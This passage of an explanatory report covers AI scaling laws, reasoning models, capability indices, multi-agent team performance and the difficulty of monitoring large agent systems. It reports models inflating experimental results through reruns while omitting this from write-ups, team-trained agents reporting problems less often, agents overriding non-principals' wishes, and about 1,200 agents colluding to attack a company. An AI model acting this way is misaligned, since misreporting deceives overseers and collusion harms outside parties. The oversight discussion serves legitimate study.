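| 10 times the text | 10× | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 10 times both | 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited amounts of both | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

With the corrected constants, model size and the amount of training text matter about equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as computing increases, because the exponents for model size (α) and training text (β) are nearly equal.

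Developers can also trade model size against the amount of training text, within limits. A model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss if it trained on 2.6 times as much text. Training would take 30 per cent more computing, but each answer would take half as much. A model a tenth of Chinchilla's size could not reach that loss with any amount of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much computing went into a model.

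The formula is less reliable for models much larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in DeepMind's data and used it to predict the larger ones. The formula's errors grew with the gap in computing. A revised formula proposed in *Skaling* (2026) cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds on one collection of training runs, but it barely improved the furthest extrapolations. The largest known run used nearly a thousand times as much computing as Chinchilla, so loss forecasts for future runs are rough.

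### Why a small fall in loss can matter

In the worked example, the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent. This small gain compounds over a passage, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 100 tokens, the better model would give the real text about 200,000 times the probability that the weaker model would.

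The average also doesn't show where the improvement occurs. Many tokens are easy to predict, and many others are unpredictable but unimportant, such as the choice between two synonyms. A few tokens, such as the result of a sum, determine whether an answer is right. They make up such a small share of the text that a model could go from usually getting them wrong to usually getting them right with hardly any change in loss.

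Models with similar losses can differ noticeably in ability. The formula gives a difference in loss of only 0.03 to 0.06 between Gopher and Chinchilla, depending on the constants. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, which was over seven percentage points more than Gopher. Chinchilla's training also differed in a few technical details, so its better ratio of text to parameters may not explain the entire gain.

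Some abilities seem to appear only once a model predicts text accurately enough. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters throughout training. Models with the same loss, a measure of prediction error, tended to get similar scores whatever their size. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and then their scores climbed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems among these tests. A developer can't predict such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of weaker models, because those scores are flat.

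Long tasks magnify small improvements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a model that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a 50 per cent chance of success is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent, H, the number of steps a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing without a mistake, is about 69 at 99 per cent accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9 per cent. On a test of single steps, the more accurate model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher.

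Sinha and colleagues then tested this on real models. They gave each model a list of words with a number beside each, and asked it to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake. The models didn't quite behave as the formula assumes, because they became less accurate as they went on, especially when earlier turns contained their own mistakes. Letting the models reason before answering fixed this, but making them larger did not.

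### Thinking for longer

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it learns to do so mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or by running code. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. No person has to write out the correct reasoning, so the method needs far less human text, but it does need problems whose answers a computer can check.

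Longer reasoning helps because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence for one token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can start from there on the next token. The main drawback is the wait. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^15 FLOP, about two seconds of an H100's arithmetic, but at 20 milliseconds per token the user waits more than three minutes.

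Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps of the running-total task a model could complete in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, completed over 100, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100.

Extra reasoning time does little to improve accuracy on easy problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gave several models basic arithmetic with different limits on how long they could reason. GPT-5 scored 97 per cent at both medium and high effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 92 per cent with no reasoning to 93 and then back to 92. Models this close to a perfect score had little room to improve, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning helps on hard problems.

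### Epoch's capability index

Any single test stops being useful once all the best models get nearly full marks, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models over several years. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty from the results of the models that took it, and gives each model the index value that best explains its scores. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

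According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while the best score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that still holds, the tasks get about 2.3 times longer each year at 6 points a year, and about 7 times longer at 14 points.

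Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the speed-up also appeared on three other measures. Progress had accelerated on METR's time horizon and on a group of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at an unusual machine-learning problem and no outside tools. Epoch could not say how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer reasoning, because developers introduced both within a few months of each other. The measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming problems, whose answers computers can check easily.

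*General capability*, an online essay on measuring AI progress, makes the more basic criticism that the distance between two index scores depends on the statistical model behind them. Similarly, the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 needn't represent the same difference in ability as the gap between 115 and 130. People also choose tests to suit the AI models available at the time, so the index and METR's time horizon may have accelerated together because of a shared measurement flaw.

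Comparing two closely related models avoids some of this trouble. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, built from it, four weeks later. V3 scores 133 on the index and R1 scores 140, and their error ranges don't overlap. At 6 points a year, a gain of 7 points would have taken more than a year. The two models are the same size and had the same initial training, so the gain must come from the reasoning and the training that produced it.

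### The argument over a scaling wall

In 2025 and 2026, many people argued that bigger models would soon stop bringing worthwhile gains, partly because the supply of text is limited. With the corrected constants, a model trained on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would never get below a loss of 1.89, even with unlimited parameters. Developers have much more text than that, but they can't keep multiplying it by ten.

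Sceptics also pointed to diminishing returns. The scaling laws imply them, because each equal cut in the avoidable loss takes many times more computing than the last. Some researchers also doubted that reasoning would help for long. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) claimed that reasoning models offer only an "illusion of thinking", because they fail once a puzzle becomes long enough. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models follow the right plan for many steps before they slip, which suggests that they execute plans unreliably rather than that they cannot reason.

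In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers expected physical limits to leave only another year or two of worthwhile scaling. He argued that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, while chips have few big improvements left because moving data takes so much more time and energy than arithmetic.

Dettmers is right about the resources, since most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. But he was too pessimistic about chips. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

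The models have kept improving too. The best index score rose from 155 in December 2025, when his essay appeared, to 162 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. In November 2026, Epoch still estimated the trend at 14 points a year.

No limit to AI's mathematical ability has appeared, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on an index. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Live Science reported in September that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a large group of agents. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks, but they accepted that AI can now solve major ones.

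None of this shows that larger models alone would have produced these gains. No training run of known size has exceeded Grok 4's, so the best models may have improved since mid-2025 without much more training compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it appeared in February 2025, scored 138, which was 8 points above the company's earlier general model, GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, had scored 141 a month before. The sceptics had a reasonable case that making models bigger was no longer the best use of money, but they were wrong to expect progress to slow as a result.

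### Size, text, methods and thinking time

Epoch's scores for individual models help to separate the causes of progress. Each pair in the next table differs mainly in one respect.

| Main difference | Models compared | Index scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times the parameters | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion | 115 and 129 | 14 |
| 7 times the text, and better methods | Llama 2 and Llama 3, both with 70 billion | 114 and 123 | 9 |
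| Reasoning, and training for it | Qwen3-235B without and with reasoning (July 2025) | 139 and 145 | 6 |
| Nearly two years of newer methods, including reasoning | Llama 3.1 with 405 billion and Qwen 3.6 with 35 billion | 129 and 145 | 16 |

Larger models score higher, but the gains diminish with size. Increasing the parameter count from 8 to 70 billion added 10 points, and increasing it further to 405 billion added less than 4. The error range for the smallest of these models is 17 points wide, so the exact rate of improvement is uncertain.

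The Llama models also show why total computing is a better guide to capability than size. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores 116, slightly more than Llama 2 with 70 billion. Meta trained the smaller model on about seven times as much text, so the two took similar amounts of computing to train.

The last row shows the effect of better methods. Qwen 3.6 has less than a tenth as many parameters as the largest Llama and uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, yet it scores 16 points higher. It partly makes up for its smaller size by reasoning for longer. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to do well on tests. Small models can also learn from the output of large ones, so the row doesn't prove that small models could have reached this level if nobody had built large ones first.

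Better methods depend on computing, because researchers have to try out many ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12 and 23 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. A company with more chips can therefore discover better methods sooner, though its rivals may then copy them for much less.

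### Where computing was not enough

If AI systems could invent better methods on their own, more computing would directly speed up the search. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether they can. Epoch AI chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had finished training too early to have learned about it. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, and was asked to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one.

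By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, and Sol's small success seems to have come from methods it had already learned.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, so that chance would raise the score. Records of their reasoning show that both recognised this would mislead. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A researcher would have to check all such work by hand, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

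Newer models had probably seen the human technique in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding it from memory, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. So models also had trouble carrying out an idea, even when they didn't have to think of it.

This is one task with a handful of models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. High test scores also don't guarantee good work elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

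Epoch's test did not vary the amount of chip time, so it can't show whether 30,000 hours would have led to a better technique than 3,000. But both models used some of their chip time on reruns that could not produce new information, which suggests that a shortage of chips was not their main problem.

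## When do many AI systems working together outperform one?

Ten copies of a model rarely do ten times as much useful work as one. They tend to make the same mistakes, some have to wait for others to finish, and sharing information takes time. Using several copies works best when the work splits into separate parts, or when a right answer is easy to recognise among many attempts. Even then, much of the gain often comes from the extra computing rather than from the copies working together.

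### Shared mistakes

Suppose several agents answer the same yes-or-no question and the majority decides. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a vote among three is right 78 per cent of the time and a vote among eleven is right 92 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, a vote among eleven is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one agent. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If eleven independent agents are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time.

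Real groups fall between independence and complete agreement, and statisticians describe their position with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If N agents each make an estimate with variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, then the average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of N_eff independent estimates would have variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

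N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent ones. A hundred count as about 4.8, and no number of agents can count as more than 1/ρ, or 5.

The formula covers agents that answer the same question and pool their answers. It doesn't cover agents that each do a different part of a job, and it underestimates the group when somebody can tell which answer is right. If a program can check each attempt, one success is enough. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem will probably fail, but 50 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of including a solution. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check a formal proof. Correlation still reduces the benefit, since 50 copies of a model may all miss the same idea.

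### Steps that have to wait

Even agents with no errors in common can't speed up a job indefinitely. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the best possible result. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N workers, the job gets done faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed ten times, however many agents are added. If half the work is sequential, the limit is two times.

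### The cost of keeping in touch

Amdahl's law leaves out the time agents spend communicating. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) estimates this time by assuming that each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of each agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each has n − 1 links and spends c(n − 1) of its time on them. In a hierarchy where every agent except the top one reports to one superior, there are only n − 1 links in total. Each link takes up the time of two agents, so the average agent spends 2c(n − 1)/n of its time coordinating.

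With c = 0.15, the two arrangements soon diverge:

| Number of agents | Time spent coordinating if all talk to all | Average time spent coordinating in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 60% | 24% |
| 9 | 120% | 27% |
| 100 | 1,485% | 30% |

Nine agents can't all talk to each other at this rate, because each would need to spend 120 per cent of its time communicating. In a hierarchy of nine, the average is 27 per cent, and it never exceeds 2c, or 30 per cent, however large the hierarchy grows.

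Even with that average, one agent can be overloaded. If eight agents all report directly to the ninth, the ninth has eight links and again needs 120 per cent of its time to coordinate. Putting two team leaders in between, each with three subordinates, solves the problem. The agent at the top then spends 30 per cent of its time coordinating, the leaders 60 per cent and the others 15 per cent. But information now takes longer to cross the group, and each leader that summarises it may leave out something important.

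### Thirty agents that count as one or two

In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling together each pulled less hard as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar decline in groups of language models. They assumed that the correlation between agents' answers is ρ = aN^(−b), where N is the number of agents, and estimated a and b from experiments. If b is zero, the correlation stays the same as agents are added, and the effective team size (the equivalent number of independent agents) cannot exceed 1/a. If b is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. It grows in proportion to the team only if b is at least 1.

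Most of the tests used open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30. Each agent answered a question alone, read the other agents' answers, and then revised its own twice. The questions came from two difficult multiple-choice tests and a set of arithmetic word problems. The rule closely fitted all 44 combinations of model, test and procedure, and results from teams of up to five predicted those for larger teams to within about 12 per cent on average.

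When copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B debated, b was close to zero. Their effective team size levelled off at about 1.2 on the multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on the word problems. On one of the multiple-choice tests, the agents' first answers already had a correlation of 0.97, so debate did not cause the small effective team size. On the word problems, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after the agents read each other's answers.

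Debate still made the answers more accurate, but most of the gain seems to have come from agents reconsidering their answers rather than from reading each other's. In a second version of the experiment, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, and accuracy rose by up to 18 percentage points. Real debate came within 3 points of the same result. In a third version, agents read answers to unrelated questions, which worked about as well on the word problems.

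These effective sizes measure how varied the answers are, not how useful they are. Thirty agents that all give the same right answer also count as one. When agents revised their answers to the word problems without seeing anyone else's, the effective size of a 30-agent team rose to about 6, but much of the variety came from different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured only whether answers were right or wrong, they still found a ceiling. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral raised it. Stronger models may be better at judging when another agent is right, so these particular ceilings may not apply to them. The cause of the ceilings probably still applies, since copies of a strong model also share their training.

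### The search for a best team size

If extra agents add less and less while coordination takes more and more work, performance should peak at some team size and then fall. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) reported this inverted-U pattern in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They had one to eight copies of a model take turns discussing a question for three rounds. Each agent read the whole conversation so far, and the first agent wrote the final answer. Teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse as agents were added, while teams of models with about 70 billion often improved at first and then declined.

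In one test, Qwen2.5-72B answered 60.78 per cent of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 72.55 per cent with four and 64.71 per cent with eight. The length of the conversation alone might have confused the model, so the researchers used meaningless filler to make every conversation equally long. The peak remained, and they concluded that coordination itself caused the decline.

The exact peak deserves little weight. The test had 17 questions in each subject, and the researchers ran each one three times, so the three scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. A few lucky guesses could have produced that pattern. The researchers also apply the inverted U only to cases where at least two team sizes did as well as a single agent, so some of the initial rise comes from how they selected the cases. The fall in returns is more believable than the ideal team size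 of four, because it appeared with different models and in a second style of discussion. Token use also counts against large teams, since every agent reads what all the others have written and the number of tokens therefore grows with the square of the team's size.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A team discussing exam questions has little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that take many steps and require tools, including browsing the web, analysing company finances, repairing software and planning moves in a game. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. A centralised team had a coordinator, a decentralised team let its members talk directly to each other, and a hybrid team had a coordinator and also let its members talk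 directly.

The experiment tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave every configuration the same tools, instructions and total amount of computation, so each agent in a team could use less computation than an agent working alone. The experiment therefore shows whether dividing a fixed amount of computation among several agents helps, but not whether adding agents helps when the total can grow.

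Whether teams outperformed a single agent depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides into separate enquiries, centralised teams scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent (a relative gain, roughly equivalent to a rise from 30 to 54 per cent correct). On the planning game, where each move restricts the next, every kind of team scored at least 39 per cent lower than a single agent, and independent teams scored 70.0 per cent lower. Web browsing was in between, with a gain of 9.2 per cent for decentralised teams.

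Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to divided knowledge. A single agent can refer back to everything it has seen, but agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages. Mistakes also spread, multiplying 17.2-fold in independent teams, which had no checks, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked for them.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could get more than about 45 per cent of a task right. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination takes as much work as before. The threshold is only a rough average, since the statistical model behind it accounts for 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The model was better at predicting which arrangement would work best, and was right for 87 per cent of the configurations that the researchers held back to test it.

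The threshold also needn't apply when a team has more computing than a single agent. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the best single agent scored 83.73 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, while a multi-agent version scored 86.57 per cent. The gain is modest, but it removed about a sixth of the remaining errors when accuracy was already far above 45 per cent.

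### A model trained to work in a team

Developers had trained most of the models in these experiments to work alone. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, instead trained a model called Avalon-M1-Mini to run whole organisations. It has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. One copy acts as chief executive. It studies the task, hires up to eight specialists and gives each a role. All the agents have the same parameters, so a data engineer differs from an analyst only in its instructions and what it has read. They share files, post on a message board and can read one another's full working records.

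The developers used reinforcement learning, but they rewarded each team as a whole without trying to work out which agents had contributed to the result. They set a time limit so that teams could score more by working in parallel, and raised it from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalised teams that used fewer specialists than allowed, so the model did not learn its team sizes entirely from what worked.

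To find out whether teamwork or extra computing caused any gain, the researchers added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-specialist team. In the other, eight agents made separate attempts without communicating, and another copy of the model chose the best. The scores in per cent were:

| Test | One agent | Two specialists | Four specialists | Eight specialists | One agent thinking longer | Best of eight separate attempts |
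|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web search | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the proofs, eight specialists raised the score from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent, but a single agent that thought for longer reached 38.8. Across the 11 tests where the eight-specialist team beat a single agent, a single agent achieved about four fifths of the total gain by thinking for longer. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing more tokens, which a single agent can also do.

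The team was much faster, however. It took 48 minutes per proof problem, compared with 132 for the single agent, which needed about three times as long across all the tests. The researchers calculated these times at a fixed rate of 50 tokens per second to exclude delays caused by other users. They adapted this method from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, along with an experiment that gives teams and single agents the same amount of time. In their version, which used research questions, the team did worse than a single agent only when both had three minutes, which was too short for the team to make up the time it spent on hiring and planning.

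Nine agents were only about three times as fast as one because part of the work had to be done in sequence. The longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another contained between 26 and 50 per cent of the team's tokens, compared with 11 per cent if the agents had divided the work perfectly. By Amdahl's law, roughly 17 to 44 per cent of the work was sequential, so even an unlimited number of agents could have done it only two to six times faster than one.

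On average, the eight separate attempts did almost as well as the team. They did better on web search, where one of the eight often found the answer and the selector could recognise it, but worse on professional work, which requires someone to assemble the parts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, the eight-specialist team did worse than a single agent.

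Training for teamwork seems to matter too. Nvidia built Nemotron 3 Super from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, without training it to run organisations. When Zarov and colleagues put it in charge of eight specialists, it scored lower than it did alone on 12 of 16 tests, by 2.7 points on average over all 16. Avalon-M1-Mini scored higher than it did alone on 12 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points. The researchers acknowledge that Nemotron may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools. In some tests, training as a team also made the agents less likely to report problems to people.

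### How the trained teams organised themselves

On long tasks, Avalon-M1-Mini's agents spent 12 per cent of their working time coordinating when there was one specialist and 30 per cent when there were eight. The hierarchy formula with c = 0.15 gives similar figures of 15 and 27 per cent. If every agent had communicated with every other, the figure for nine agents would have been far higher.

The hierarchy developed during training. At first nearly all the specialists reported directly to the chief executive. By the end, 11 per cent of the hires on software projects were lead engineers, up from about 1 per cent. A lead engineer built most of the product itself, rather than spending its time passing on reports as a middle manager might. The others tested, reviewed and added to the product. They read the lead's working record 15 times as often as one another's, so it served as a running summary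 of the project.

Teams that coordinated very little or a great deal scored below average. Large teams did best when they spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time coordinating, but teams with eight specialists typically spent 30 per cent. They may have been coordinating too much, although teams that run into trouble probably also need to coordinate more.

Larger teams wrote more code, but not in proportion to their size. Lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The ratio was 1.9 on tasks with a fixed specification and 3.9 on open-ended tasks. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting some. But the difference between the two kinds of task makes sense, because an open-ended task gives each added specialist something new to try.

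Even with extra time, the largest team did not outperform a single agent. On research and engineering problems that ran for up to 12 hours, teams of two and four specialists overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes. They finished with scores of 19.2 and 19.8 per cent, against 18.5 for the single agent and 18.1 for the team of eight. These differences are small enough that the ranking could change in another trial.

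### Searching together and deciding together

Looking for flaws in software is well suited to a team, because agents can search different files without waiting for each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents, including a search of this kind. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the research, reports that Anthropic set 45 agents to work on 15 open-source projects, with a forum where they could share and review findings. These agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents that worked separately found 21 using about 6.5 million.

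The team found twelve times as many flaws as the separate agents for four times the cost, but about half of its discoveries were outside the central folders that the separate agents were told to search. Within those folders, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The team's advantage was that it could decide where to look, and over time its members developed their own tools and specialities. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a developer who wants to find as many as possible has good reason to use both methods.

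Groups have more trouble when they need to combine what their members know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, different agents held different pieces of the evidence needed to choose the best option. Even the most successful groups chose correctly only about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the evidence. This resembles Sotala and Valpola's example of the economist and the physicist, who can't easily tell which parts of their knowledge the other needs. Anthropic found that agents cooperate efficiently when they use each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working as long-term colleagues with their own goals and nobody in charge.

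Cooperation is even harder when agents serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated groups of users who had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group meal. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four simulations, the group fared worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as the group grew, and others overrode the wishes of people they didn't represent.

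Ordinary remedies such as appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped agents share a budget. When agents were ordering food, blocking orders until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than trying again did. The comparison combines two difficulties, since both loyalties and information were divided among the separate agents. But people who each send their own agent into a shared project will face both at once.

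### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a team hundreds of times larger than any of these to settle one of the best-known questions in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for some 90 years nobody had known whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force.

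The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within the group. They found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Those tokens would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which the programmer Simon Willison used to estimate the cost of the whole project.

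One agent writing 50 tokens per second would need 82 years to write that much, but using many agents made it possible to do this reasoning in under four days. The agents did most of it separately, sending about one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. They also can't have come close to all conversing with one another. Ten thousand agents form 50 million pairs, almost 20 for every message, although one message may have had many readers.

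It is much harder to say whether the proof needed so many agents. OpenAI did not give the problem to a single agent, or to a small group with the same total number of tokens. Its researchers also intervened repeatedly. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had received such guidance. The researchers also replaced the model mid-run with a version trained for longer.

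A much smaller group of nearly 100 agents found an important clue by proving that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can also produce infinite speeds, even with no outside force. They worked for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours in total, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. After seeing the result, OpenAI moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

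The agents also relied on human ideas. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof draws heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build infinite speeds out of an endless series of well-behaved layers. Their version needed an outside force that was not smooth, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic started from the same ideas. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force, produced with help from several AI models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but Buckmaster has suggested that they may have had access to it.

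None of this shows that 100 agents could have solved Navier–Stokes, which is harder than either Euler problem because friction tends to smooth out the flow. The problem also suited a very large group, since the agents could pursue many approaches at once and needed only one to succeed. To measure what the other 9,900 contributed, OpenAI could run 100 agents on the same model, with the same hints and the same total of 130 billion tokens. At 50 tokens per second each, they would take about ten months.

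## Are larger and combined systems harder for their operators to control?

To direct, correct or stop an AI system, its operators have to know what it is doing, which is difficult when the system is large. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens in under four days. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read it all. Keeping up with the agents would have taken about 74,000 people reading day and night.

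Operators don't have to read every message, but one who checks a random 1 per cent will miss any particular message 99 times out of 100. OpenAI increasingly uses AI models to monitor other models during training and testing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company expected its new safeguards to add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training. If that share stays the same as systems grow, operators can expand their monitoring by buying more chips.

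The operators then have to trust the monitors. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately formed a group, and many of them attacked an outside company. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the outside investigators had so many records to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes missed evidence or confidently got things wrong.

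### More routes for error

A larger group also has more members that can go wrong. If each of N agents has an independent probability p of making a serious mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, a thousand agents have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one, and ten thousand are almost certain to. Whether this matters depends on the work. Failed attempts at a computer-checked proof do no harm, but even one mistake may be unacceptable if any agent can delete a customer's files.

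Some jobs need every agent to be right. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested this with teams whose members needed facts from one another. It reports that in teams of ten copies of one model, each agent was right 96 per cent of the time, but the whole team was right only 68.9 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, all ten agents would be right 0.96^10, or about 66 per cent, of the time, so the compounding of individual errors explains nearly all of the loss.

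It doesn't explain the results for Claude Opus 4.8. As the team grew to ten agents, each agent's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 14.7 per cent, and the agents told one another facts directly less often. An operator who had tested only a pair of them would have badly misjudged the larger team.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Size and task length can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran each task at least 30 times and split a model's error into two parts:

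error = bias² + variance.

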